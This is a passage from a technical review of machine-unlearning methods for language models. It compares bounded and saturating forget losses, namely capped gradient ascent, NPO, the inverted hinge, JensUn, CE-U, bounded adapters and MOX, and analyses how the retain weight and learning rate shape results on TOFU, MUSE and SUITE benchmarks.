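High entropy doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model could give the correct token a probability of 0.35, spread the rest evenly over the others, and still reach the threshold. Jawandhia and colleagues had a similar problem with classifiers. They skipped the forgetting step whenever the entropy on a batch exceeded 90% of the maximum. This rule skipped 98% of the batches, and accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at 58.6%.

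BLADE doesn't seem to have this problem on TOFU. The table gives results for unlearning 10 authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of utility, 1 minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and 1 minus their ROUGE score.

| | Utility | Probability of forgotten answers | ROUGE on forgotten answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.599 | 0.127 | 0.383 | 0.676 |
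| Gradient difference | 0.453 | 0.073 | 0.375 | 0.614 |
| BLADE | 0.597 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0.800 |

Unlike gradient difference, BLADE kept almost all of the model's utility. But it forgot more than a retrained model would, and it beat the retrained reference on the overall score only because the score rewards that extra forgetting.

BLADE's lead was smaller on some other tests. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, it had the best overall score of the eight methods tested, 0.818. On the news articles, it scored 0.544, behind another method at 0.577. That method collapsed when the forget set was made four times larger, while BLADE's score stayed above 0.52.

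BLADE has several other safeguards, so these results don't measure the threshold on its own. It trains only small adapters and takes three steps on retained data before each forgetting step. It also limits the retain loss, with a weight that rises whenever the loss exceeds that limit. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues therefore changed one part at a time on the Harry Potter books, running each version once.

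| Version | Score on retained questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy without the threshold | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| No limit on the retain loss | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.060 | 0.160 |

Removing the threshold lowered the overall score by only 0.04. Removing the limit on the retain loss did far more harm, even though the forget loss was still bounded and the training steps on retained data continued. This is strong evidence that a model can collapse even when the forget loss stays below a cap.

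Gradient ascent collapsed even with the other safeguards in place, including the gradient clipping at a length of 1 that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used throughout. They conclude that their method is compatible only with a bounded loss that switches itself off. The good result without the threshold doesn't support the requirement that the loss switch itself off. Replacing ascent with entropy also changes more than the bound, because ascent lowers the probability of one token while entropy spreads probability over all tokens.

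### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare capped and uncapped cross-entropy ascent with everything else held constant. The BLADE ablation comes closest, but it has no version with capped cross-entropy.

The PURGE results on CIFAR-10 don't isolate the effect of capping the forget loss. Accuracy on the retained images was 93.7% after capped ascent and 38.9% after plain gradient ascent, but Jawandhia and colleagues took the second figure from an earlier paper. Their own runs also removed the part of each forgetting update that would raise the retain loss, trained the classifier to imitate its original outputs on retained images, and froze the batch normalization. Any of these changes could account for much of the difference.

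The case for truncation is therefore mainly mathematical. Capping the forget loss gives the objective a lower bound and removes the gradient from tokens whose loss has passed the cap. It is still unknown how much of a language model's general ability this preserves in a run of ordinary length.

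## Other ways to bound the ascent

Besides using a hard cap, a developer can limit the ascent by choosing a forget loss that flattens out gradually, training the model towards a different answer, or restricting its weights, or can avoid ascent altogether. Results with these methods help show whether truncation itself matters or whether any bound would work as well.

A forget loss can have two separate safeguards. It has a *floor* if training cannot push the objective below some fixed value, and it *saturates* if its gradient fades to zero as the correct token's probability p approaches zero. A saturating loss can also have a floor, but unlike truncation it only shrinks the gradient and never removes it, so the cross-entropy on the forgotten text can keep rising, though more and more slowly.

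### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. That method uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forgotten answer as the rejected one and has no preferred answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues define the forget loss as

(2/β) · mean of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

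Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. The gradient is that of plain ascent multiplied by a weight:

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in ascent. As p approaches zero, so does the weight.

The weight fades faster for long answers, because p is the product of all the token probabilities. If β = 0.1 and the average loss per token rises by 0.9, the weight falls to 0.96 for a one-token answer but to 0.02 for a 50-token answer. The weight also applies to the whole answer, so a single very unlikely token can switch off the ascent on tokens that the model still predicts. A cap on an answer's average loss has the same weakness.

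NPO's loss cannot fall below 0, but the cross-entropy on the forgotten answer can still rise without limit. Suppose plain ascent would raise the loss on an answer by 1 at every step. With β = 1, NPO raises it by about 5.3 over the first 100 steps and by only 2.3 more over the next 900. With β = 0.1, NPO raises it by about 29 over the first 100 steps. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain ascent, so how much it slows the ascent depends on β.

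Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with gradient difference on artificial data, with 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain. Both methods included a retain loss and closely matched the retrained reference on the forgotten points within 1,200 steps. With gradient difference, the outputs on the retained points then kept moving away from the reference's, while with NPO they drifted slowly and levelled off.

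On TOFU's 20-author task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. On the 2-author task, gradient difference reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then got drastically worse, so a developer would have had to stop training at almost exactly that point. After the retain weight was tuned, NPO could remove 100 or even 180 of the 200 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

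A fading gradient does not always prevent collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes results for NPO on the MUSE news articles. Without a retain loss, the model scored 0 on both the forgotten and the retained questions, as it did with ascent alone. With a retain loss, it scored 40.5 on the retained questions but still scored 54.6 on the forgotten ones, compared with 63.9 before unlearning.

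### The inverted hinge loss

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use a loss that compares the correct token with its closest competitor:

1 + p − p*

Here p* is the probability of the most likely wrong token. The loss is 2 if the model is certain of the correct token and 0 if it is certain of the competitor. Its gradients on the logits are

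- correct token: p(1 − p + p*)
- most likely wrong token: −p*(1 + p − p*)
- any other token j: p_j(p* − p)

The last formula in the paper contains an extra −1, which must be a slip, because the gradients have to sum to zero over all the tokens.

The push on the correct token fades as p approaches zero, but training keeps raising the competitor's logit until p* approaches 1. If p is almost 0 and p* is 0.4, for example, the push on the competitor still has a strength of 0.24. In the Mira Voss example, training would therefore drive the model's probability that she lives in Rome toward 1.

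Cha and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary gradient difference, using the same retain loss for both. They took 32 passages that GPT-Neo models had memorized and trained the models until they reproduced the passages no better than unseen text. The table shows perplexity on general text (lower is better) after training all the parameters.

| Model size | Before | Ascent alone | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge |
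|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

This is good evidence that the form of the forget loss matters, because the methods had to meet the same standard of forgetting. On the smallest model, the inverted hinge did far less damage than gradient difference, even though it took about 17 passes through the forget set and gradient difference took fewer than 5. On the middle model, however, gradient difference did not harm perplexity, so there was no damage for the bounded loss to prevent.

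With small adapters, the inverted hinge was better on all three models, but forgetting was slow. Cha and colleagues sped it up by starting the adapters from the parts of the weights that mattered most for the forget set relative to the retain set. On the largest model, this improved perplexity from 22.2 to 16.0. The same change to gradient difference worsened perplexity from 61.1 to 68.7, which they attribute to faster divergence.

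The inverted hinge loss can also preserve a model's utility without making the model match the retrained reference. In results Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 20-author task, utility was 0.51 after unlearning with this loss and 0.52 before. ROUGE on the forgotten authors fell from 0.93 to 0.53, fairly close to the reference's 0.43. But forget quality stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, almost the same as before unlearning.

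### Training towards a refusal

JensUn, the method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. It measures the distance from that target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

If the model gives the next refusal token a probability of q, this loss falls from 0.69 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 1. It therefore has both an upper and a lower limit. At the first position, the push on the forgotten answer's logit has a strength of

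½·p·q·ln((1 + q)/q)

This fades as p approaches zero. At later positions, the model's context contains the refusal so far instead of the original answer, so the loss does not directly train the model to stop an answer it has already begun.

Ordinary cross-entropy towards "No idea" would also have a floor, so the main argument for the Jensen–Shannon loss is its small gradient at the start of training, when the model gives the refusal a very low probability. If that probability, q, is one in a million, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to about 2 for cross-entropy and 0.000014 for the Jensen–Shannon loss. The retain loss has no gradient at the start, because JensUn computes it as the divergence from the original model's outputs. The gradients of both terms therefore start small and grow together.

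In a test with cross-entropy-type losses, the forget gradient was much larger than the retain gradient early on, and the quality of the model's general answers dropped sharply and never recovered. With the Jensen–Shannon losses, the two gradients stayed similar in size and the quality remained stable. A floor is therefore not enough if the first steps do too much damage. The relative size of the two gradients probably matters more than their absolute size, because AdamW largely corrects for overall scale.

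The researchers tested JensUn on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a set of little-known facts. They asked about each fact in 15 phrasings, with and without other questions before it, and counted the fact as forgotten only if the model never answered correctly. JensUn reduced the share of remembered facts to 0%, and the model's general answers stayed close in quality to the original model's.

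A later test by Peleg and colleagues shows that a bounded loss can be a poor indicator of the quality of the new answers. They removed SUITE's four topics one after another from the same Llama model. All the methods below included a retain loss.

| | Forgotten facts still revealed (%) | Gibberish answers to forget questions (%) | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 |
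| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 |

JensUn often produced the start of its refusal and then kept generating text. When asked about a crisis in Britney Spears's life, it began with "No" and then repeated a phrase about the lead singer of the band No Doubt. Gradient difference and NPO answered the same question with invented scandals.

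Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ uses a natural refusal based on the model's own replies to questions about things that do not exist. During training, they also put random lengths of the original answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to break off partway. The first token gets half of the weight in the loss, because a wrong first token leads the model to get the rest of the answer wrong. JensUn++ kept the bounded loss, so the gibberish must have disappeared because of changes like these.

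The table also weakens the case against plain gradient difference, which kept more of the retained knowledge than NPO did even though its forget loss has no upper limit. On a Ministral model of similar size, NPO scored slightly higher on retained questions, 41.4 to 39.9, but the model revealed 36% of the forgotten facts after NPO and 6% after gradient difference. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method on one topic. A short run of gradient difference evidently need not collapse if the settings are well chosen and the retain data is varied.

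### Replacing the answer with other predictions

Yang's cross-entropy unlearning (CE-U) builds its target from the model's current probabilities instead of a fixed refusal. At each step, it sets the correct token's probability to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. The model then trains by ordinary descent towards this target. In the Mira Voss example, the probabilities of Oslo, Rome and Lima are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the first target is 0, 0.731 and 0.269.

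The gradient on the correct token's logit is p, the same as for the loss −ln(1 − p), which cannot fall below 0. The update therefore lowers that logit most when the model is most confident in the token, which is the reverse of ascent. One step with a step size of 1 lowers Oslo's probability from 0.844 to 0.579, while a step of ascent lowers it only to 0.808.

The next table compares the push on the correct token's logit for a one-token answer. The original model gave that token a probability of 0.999, and all the remaining probability is on one wrong token.

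| Forget loss | p = 0.999 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ascent with a cap of 3.9 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Inverted hinge | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| CE-U | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

CE-U is the only one of these losses that also corrects the weak gradient on well-memorized tokens. But a strong gradient early in training is risky, as the experiment with cross-entropy towards a refusal showed.

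Yang tested CE-U on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and no retain loss. Forget quality was 0.16 when forgetting 2 authors, 0.002 for 10 and about 10⁻⁸ for 20, with utilities of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55. Only the first forget quality exceeds the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of training passes ranged from one to eight, so these results depended on choosing a good stopping point.

The target adds no information about what a sensible answer would be. It keeps the model's current odds between the wrong tokens, and those odds change as the model changes. When Yang asked where one of the forgotten authors was born, the model repeated "Honorable member" over and over.

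Yang also describes a general version in which the correct token keeps a chosen probability r in the target. The gradient on its logit becomes p − r, which is zero when p equals r. With r = 0.02, training would hold the loss on "Oslo" at about 3.9. A cap of 3.9 only stops training from pushing the loss higher, whereas this version also lowers the loss if it overshoots. This would be a natural way to match a retrained reference, but choosing r for each token raises the missing targets problem again, and Yang leaves it as a proposal.

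Smoothed gradient ascent, from Pang and colleagues, is a target-based method in a weaker sense. It pairs each forgotten example with K − 1 "normal" ones, which are either similar retained examples or harmless text from another model. A *smoothing rate* r sets the normal examples' influence. The forgotten example's loss has a coefficient of −(1 − r(K − 1)/K), and each normal example's loss has a coefficient of −r/K. The signs in the paper's equations are inconsistent, so these coefficients follow its definition of the labels.

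If r is negative, the model learns the normal examples while doing gradient ascent on the forgotten one. With r = −2 and K = 4, the coefficients are −2.5 for the forgotten example and 0.5 for each of the three normal ones. Dividing by 2.5 gives gradient difference with λ = 0.6 and a specially chosen retain set. For any negative r, the equivalent λ is below 1. The forget loss has no upper limit, and its gradient does not fade.

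When Pang and colleagues made OPT-2.7B forget Harry Potter, the best smoothing rate reduced perplexity from about 10⁷¹ under plain ascent to 670,000, which is still a loss of 13.4 per token. The original model's perplexity was 15.6, and ordinary gradient difference gave 16.2. On TOFU's 2-author task, smoothing raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 with little loss of utility. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, smoothing with normal examples from the retain set brought no improvement, but normal examples from GPT-4o-mini raised forget quality from 0.007 to 0.27, so the choice of examples can matter a good deal.

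### Bounding the weights

Garg and colleagues keep the plain cross-entropy loss and restrict the weights instead. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, A·Bᵀ, to a frozen weight matrix W₀. They pass every entry of the product through a bounded function φ:

W = W₀ + φ(A·Bᵀ)

The function φ that bounds the weight update is either the hyperbolic tangent or sin(ωx) with ω = 100, so no entry of the weight matrix can change by more than 1, however long the ascent lasts. The method applies φ only in the feedforward layers, where growth was fastest. Applying φ to the original weights would not work, because it would overwrite what the model knows.

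The gradient of the loss on the logits still approaches full strength as p approaches zero. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs, so it weakens the gradient that reaches A and B. The sine rises and falls, so continued updates can move a weight back. The bound is very loose. In a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 entries, the square root of the summed squared changes could still reach 4,096.

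The table shows results for Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 20-author task, all with gradient difference and adapters.

| | Forget quality | Utility | ROUGE, forgotten authors | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adapters | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Sine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

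The large improvement over ordinary adapters shows that gradient difference can work well without any change to the loss, although the model trained with the sine function overshot the reference on ROUGE. On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, perplexity after unlearning was 31.8 with ordinary adapters, 18.2 with the hyperbolic tangent and 10.9 with the sine. In the paper's table, the sine version on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a forget quality of 0.42 to 0.48 and lost at most 0.02 of utility, but the paper's text gives higher scores.

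At least part of the sine's benefit seems to come from more flexible updates rather than from boundedness. An ordinary rank-4 adapter can change a matrix in only four independent directions, but taking the sine of every entry usually removes that restriction. Forget quality rose as Garg and colleagues increased ω up to about 100, even though the sine stays between −1 and 1 for every ω.

### Memorizing in order to forget

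MOX, the method in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, trains a copy of the model by ordinary descent to memorize the forget set even better. A KL penalty keeps the copy's outputs on the retain set close to the original's. The method then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction:

θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorized)

If memorizing raises a parameter from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, then α = 4 gives it a final value of 1.6.

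This works to the extent that a model's outputs change in proportion to small changes in its parameters, so that reversing the changes made by learning causes forgetting. The researchers found that memorizing moved the model in almost the opposite direction from NPO. However, their proof that descent avoids collapse covers only the memorizing copy, not the model produced by extrapolation.

No gradient is applied to the final model, so training does not have to handle p approaching zero. The strength α sets how far the parameters move, and a developer can try several values without retraining. Computing five versions took 4.7 seconds. One possible weakness is that the original model often already knows the forget set well. Training it to memorize that set then produces only small gradients, and the resulting direction may not closely match what the model learned earlier.

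The table gives results on the MUSE news articles.

| | Score on forgotten questions | Score on retained questions | Privacy leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

MOX kept nearly all of the retained knowledge up to α = 4, while gradient difference halved it on the same benchmark. But no single α matched the reference on every measure. The model came closest to it on forgotten knowledge at about α = 1, where a membership inference attack could still easily recognize the articles. Privacy leakage crossed zero between α = 4 and α = 8, by which point the model knew far less about the articles than the reference did.

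On TOFU, the advantage was smaller. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, forget quality peaked at 0.063 for α = 4, just above the usual threshold, compared with 0.027 for gradient difference. Forget quality fell to 0.032 at α = 8, so extrapolation can overshoot, as ascent can.

### How they compare with a hard cap

The evidence supports some limit on the ascent, but not a hard cap in particular. The GPT-Neo comparison is the clearest case, since the inverted hinge avoided damage under the same forgetting standard. Bounded adapters and MOX also did well without truncation. None of these experiments included capped cross-entropy, so they don't show how it would have compared.

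A cap lets the developer choose the loss at which the ascent stops, whereas with a saturating loss the final value depends on the length of training and on the retain loss. A cap also needs only one copy of the model in memory, while NPO needs two and MOX needs three, although MOX can do its extrapolation outside the graphics processor. The main disadvantage of a cap is that it doesn't train the model to give another answer in place of the forgotten one.

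| Method | Bounded value | Fading gradient on the forgotten token | Needs the original model as a reference | Control over the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Floor of −c | Zero above the cap | No | None |
| NPO | Floor of 0 | Yes, at a rate that depends on β | Yes | None |
| Inverted hinge | Between 0 and 2 | Yes, but the push on its competitor lasts longer | No | Favours the most likely wrong token |
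| JensUn | Between 0 and 0.69 per token | Yes | Yes, for the retain loss | Refusal, often followed by gibberish |
| CE-U | Floor of 0 | Yes | No | Keeps the odds between wrong tokens |
| Smoothed ascent | No | No | No | Indirect, through normal examples |
| Bounded adapters | Only through a loose limit on the weights | No | No separate copy | None |
| MOX | No ascent loss, and α sets the distance | Does not apply | Yes | None in the basic version |

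## How the weight between ascent and descent changes the result

Plain gradient difference has no cap or fading gradient to stop the ascent, so a developer has to control it through the retain weight λ, the learning rate η and the length of training. The right value for each setting depends on the others, and a λ that works in one run can fail in another.

### What a fixed weight controls

The objective λ·L_r − L_f, where λ is the retain weight, can fall even when both losses rise, as long as the forget loss rises by more than λ times as much as the retain loss. With λ = 2, any rise above 0.2 in the forget loss outweighs a rise of 0.1 in the retain loss. The weight does not limit how far the retain loss can rise, because the forget loss can keep rising too. At the same λ, a rise of 40 in the forget loss would outweigh a rise of almost 20 in the retain loss.

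The weight λ stays constant while the gradients it balances change. Before weighting, the gradient on a correct token's logit has a magnitude of 1 minus that token's probability, in both ascent and descent. The table shows the λ that would make the gradients for one retained token and one forgotten token equal in magnitude.

| Probability of forgotten token | Probability of retained token | λ for equal pushes |
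|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

At the start, λ = 1 balances ascent and descent. By the time the forgotten token's probability has halved, the ascent is about 50 times as strong as the descent. With λ = 2, the two become equal again only when the retained token's probability has dropped to about a half. Setting λ = 99 would prevent that drop, but the descent would then be 99 times as strong as the ascent at the start, and the model might never begin to forget.

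Real gradients also depend on how the parameters affect the logits, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Peleg and colleagues describe a similar shift for the bounded losses of JensUn++. The forget gradient dominates at first, because the model still matches the original on the retain set. Later it vanishes, and the retain loss drives most of the updates. In plain gradient difference the forget gradient never fades, so the retain loss doesn't come to dominate unless it gets much worse.

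*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* derives an upper limit on the retain error for a method that takes smaller steps in ascent than in descent. If the method adds no noise to the weights, the part of the limit that depends on λ is proportional to (1 + 1/(2λ))². This part is 2.25 times as large at λ = 1 as at a very high λ, which seems a modest increase. But the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and parameters that stay within a fixed distance of each other, so it excludes runaway ascent by assumption.

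### Why the weight and the learning rate are hard to separate

If the retain and forget terms each have their own weight, doubling both weights under plain gradient descent has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In the earlier two-parameter example, with g_r = (2, 1), g_f = (−1, 2) and a step size of 0.1, one step changes the parameters by (−0.3, 0.1). Doubling both weights makes the change (−0.6, 0.2), as does doubling the step size to 0.2 instead.

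Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Doubling every gradient doubles both quantities, so the ratio stays the same. On the first step, each parameter moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient.

| Retain weight, forget weight | Forget loss, plain descent | Retain loss, plain descent | Forget loss, Adam | Retain loss, Adam |
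|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2, 2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2, 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5, 1 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The last two rows show that raising λ can weaken forgetting under Adam. Under plain descent, the forget loss still rises by 0.5 because the two gradients are perpendicular, so the extra descent doesn't interfere with the ascent. But Adam's step has a roughly fixed size, so a stronger retain term leaves less of it for forgetting. At a retain weight of 5, the forget loss even falls. A developer who raises λ under Adam may need a higher learning rate or more steps to forget as much as before.

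Adam doesn't perfectly cancel the common scale of the loss weights. It adds a small constant to the denominator, which matters when gradients are tiny, and a change of scale during training affects the updates until the running averages adjust. Gradient clipping also depends on scale, because larger loss weights make more gradients exceed the clipping threshold.

The make-up of the batches can change the balance even when λ is fixed. Suppose a batch has 8 forgotten answers of 10 tokens and 8 retained answers of 50 tokens. If the code averages each group separately, the weight is the λ the developer set. If it adds up the signed losses of all 480 tokens and divides by 480, the retained answers count five times as much as the forgotten ones, so a nominal λ of 1 has the effect of 5. Extra training steps on retained data, such as the three that BLADE takes before each forgetting step, also shift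 the balance toward retention.

### The SUITE tests

Peleg and colleagues report unusually detailed results for gradient difference at different settings. They used SUITE's Challenger topic, which has 25 facts, so each fact counts for 4 percentage points. The table below shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Retain weight λ | Revealed by direct or indirect questions (%) | Revealed by reverse questions (%) | Revealed by any question (%) | Score on retained questions |
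|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 56 | 8 | 60 | 47.4 |

As the weight λ increases from 1, the model forgets less and retains more, as expected. At λ = 5, it reveals 15 of the 25 facts, but few of them in answer to reverse questions. Those questions mostly share one answer, the name of the topic, so the ascent on that answer adds up across many examples.

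The result at λ = 0.5 is odd, since a weaker retain term should leave more room for forgetting, yet the model revealed 17 facts, compared with none at λ = 1. The table shows single runs, so chance could account for some of the gap. But a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷, revealing 48% of the facts at λ = 0.5 and 8% at λ = 1. NPO also forgot less at 0.5 than at 1 on all three models tested, though on Llama the difference was one fact.

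One possible cause is runaway ascent. With a weak retain term, the loss on some tokens may rise sharply early on, and their gradients may then outweigh those of facts the model still knows. But this should also damage retained knowledge, and the retained score was 5 points higher at a weight of 0.5 than at 1.

The numbers better fit a shortcut in which the model learns to avoid the answers only in the wordings it meets during training. This would raise the forget loss but leave the facts accessible through other wordings. Each training batch pairs forget questions with retain questions of similar form, so a crude shortcut would also raise the retain loss, and a larger λ would discourage it. When Peleg and colleagues removed the pairing at λ = 2, the share of revealed facts rose from 4% to 40%, while the retained score rose slightly, from 45.2 to 46.2. The λ = 0.5 results show the same combination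 of more revealed facts and a slightly higher retained score. Comparing the forget loss on training wordings with the loss on new ones would test this explanation directly.

The learning rate matters just as much. The next table shows results with λ = 1 for the Llama model and for a Ministral model of similar size.

| Model | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Revealed by any question (%) | Score on retained questions |
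|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | – | 100 | 51.1 |
| Llama | 3 | 40 | 45.8 |
| Llama | 4 | 8 | 43.8 |
| Llama | 5 | 0 | 41.4 |
| Llama | 10 | 0 | 39.7 |
| Ministral, original | – | 100 | 58.5 |
| Ministral | 1 | 72 | 52.6 |
| Ministral | 2 | 24 | 46.9 |
| Ministral | 3 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Ministral | 5 | 0 | 37.2 |

A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ left the Llama model with 10 of the 25 facts and the Ministral model with none. On both models, the retained score kept falling after all the facts were gone, so the additional ascent only did harm by these measures. On Qwen, raising the learning rate from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10 × 10⁻⁷ increased the share of revealed facts from 8% to 20% and lowered the retained score from 43.1 to 39.8.

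Raising λ and lowering the learning rate are partly interchangeable. On Ministral, doubling λ at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ gave 12% revealed and a retained score of 45.7. Both figures fall between the λ = 1 results at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. On Llama, λ = 2 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ did slightly better on both measures than λ = 1 at 4 × 10⁻⁷, but it forgot only one more fact.

The search may have missed better combinations of learning rate and λ, because Peleg and colleagues chose a learning rate first and then varied λ at that rate. The Llama run with λ = 5 had the best retained score of all the gradient difference runs on that model, and under Adam it may have needed only larger steps.

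### Different weights for different models

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tuned gradient difference separately for two models. They had first trained the models on invented people's personal details, such as email addresses and driver's license numbers. Training on each group's details could change only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. This let the researchers apply gradient difference to just the parameters assigned to the people whose details the model had to forget.

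| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forget weight | 5 | 1 |
| Retain weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent λ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Under plain gradient descent, these settings would make the forgetting step ten times as large for the smaller model as for the larger one, and the retaining step four times as large. But the models come from different generations of the OLMo family, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

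Both values of λ are well below the 2 that worked on SUITE, yet neither model collapsed. In the test on email addresses, both models reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten answers and all of the tokens in the retained ones, and their MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points. This is probably because the ascent could not change the parameters assigned to the retained people, so the retain loss had little to repair. A developer who doesn't know where a model stores its knowledge can't assume that such a low weight will work.

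The same search gave an even larger difference for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model as a reference. Its equivalent λ was 0.003 for the smaller model and 0.17 for the larger one, a factor of 50. Even with the tuned weights, the larger model lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU.

### Whether reweighting can remove the harm

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, which introduces MOX, argues that no choice of weights can remove the harm from ascent. It compares two objectives on TOFU, L_r − βL_f and L_r + βL_f, where β = 1/λ. The first is gradient difference, and the second trains the model on both the retain and forget sets. At every β tested, gradient difference reduced utility on real-world questions more and moved the model further from the original.

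This shows that ascent does harm across a range of weights, but it compares ascent with ordinary training on text the model already knows, which barely changes the model and doesn't make it forget anything. As β approaches zero, the two objectives become identical, so the extra harm must disappear along with the forgetting. The comparison doesn't measure how much harm comes with a given amount of forgetting, which a developer needs to know.

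The paper also raises the weight on the forget term from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to lowering λ from 1 to 0.2. The results of gradient ascent and NPO changed drastically, while MOX's results stayed fairly stable as its extrapolation strength varied. However, the forget weight and extrapolation strength have different units, and the range for λ leaves out values above 1, where gradient difference did best on SUITE.

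### The best possible result in a linear model

For linear regression, theory can separate a badly chosen λ from a limit of the method itself. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, consider a developer who has the original model, the forget set and a random sample of the retained data. The aim is to estimate the parameters that best fit the retained data. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

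√(p/N_r) + min(ωδ, 1) · √(p/n)

where

- p is the number of parameters;
- N_r is the number of retained examples, and n is the number in the sample;
- ω is the share of the original data that the model has to forget;
- δ is the distance between the parameters that best fit the forgotten data and those that best fit the retained data.

The term √(p/N_r) is the error of full retraining, and the rest is the error added by having only a sample. The result requires, among other things, that the developer retains at least half of the data and that p is small compared with both n and the square root of the total number of examples.

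Xie and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for gradient difference. It assumes independent examples without extreme values, features that vary by a limited but nonzero amount in every direction, and far fewer parameters than examples in either the forget set or the sample. It also requires a large enough weight λ on the retain loss. With squared errors, both losses are quadratic, and the objective has a minimum only if the weighted retain loss curves more steeply than the forget loss in every direction. This holds if λ exceeds the forget loss's largest curvature divided by the retain loss's smallest. The theorem requires λ to be at least twice a similar ratio.

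A model with one parameter θ shows why meeting this condition is not enough. Suppose a slope of 2 fits the retained data best and a slope of 1 fits the forgotten data best. The feature varies equally in both sets, and the forgotten examples make up 10% of the data. The original model then has a slope of 1.9. Apart from constants, gradient difference minimizes λ(θ − 2)² − (θ − 1)², so for any λ above 1 its solution is

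θ = 2 + 1/(λ − 1)

| λ | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No minimum | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

At λ = 2, which satisfies the condition, the error is ten times that of the original model. Gradient difference has a lower error than the original model only when λ is above 11.

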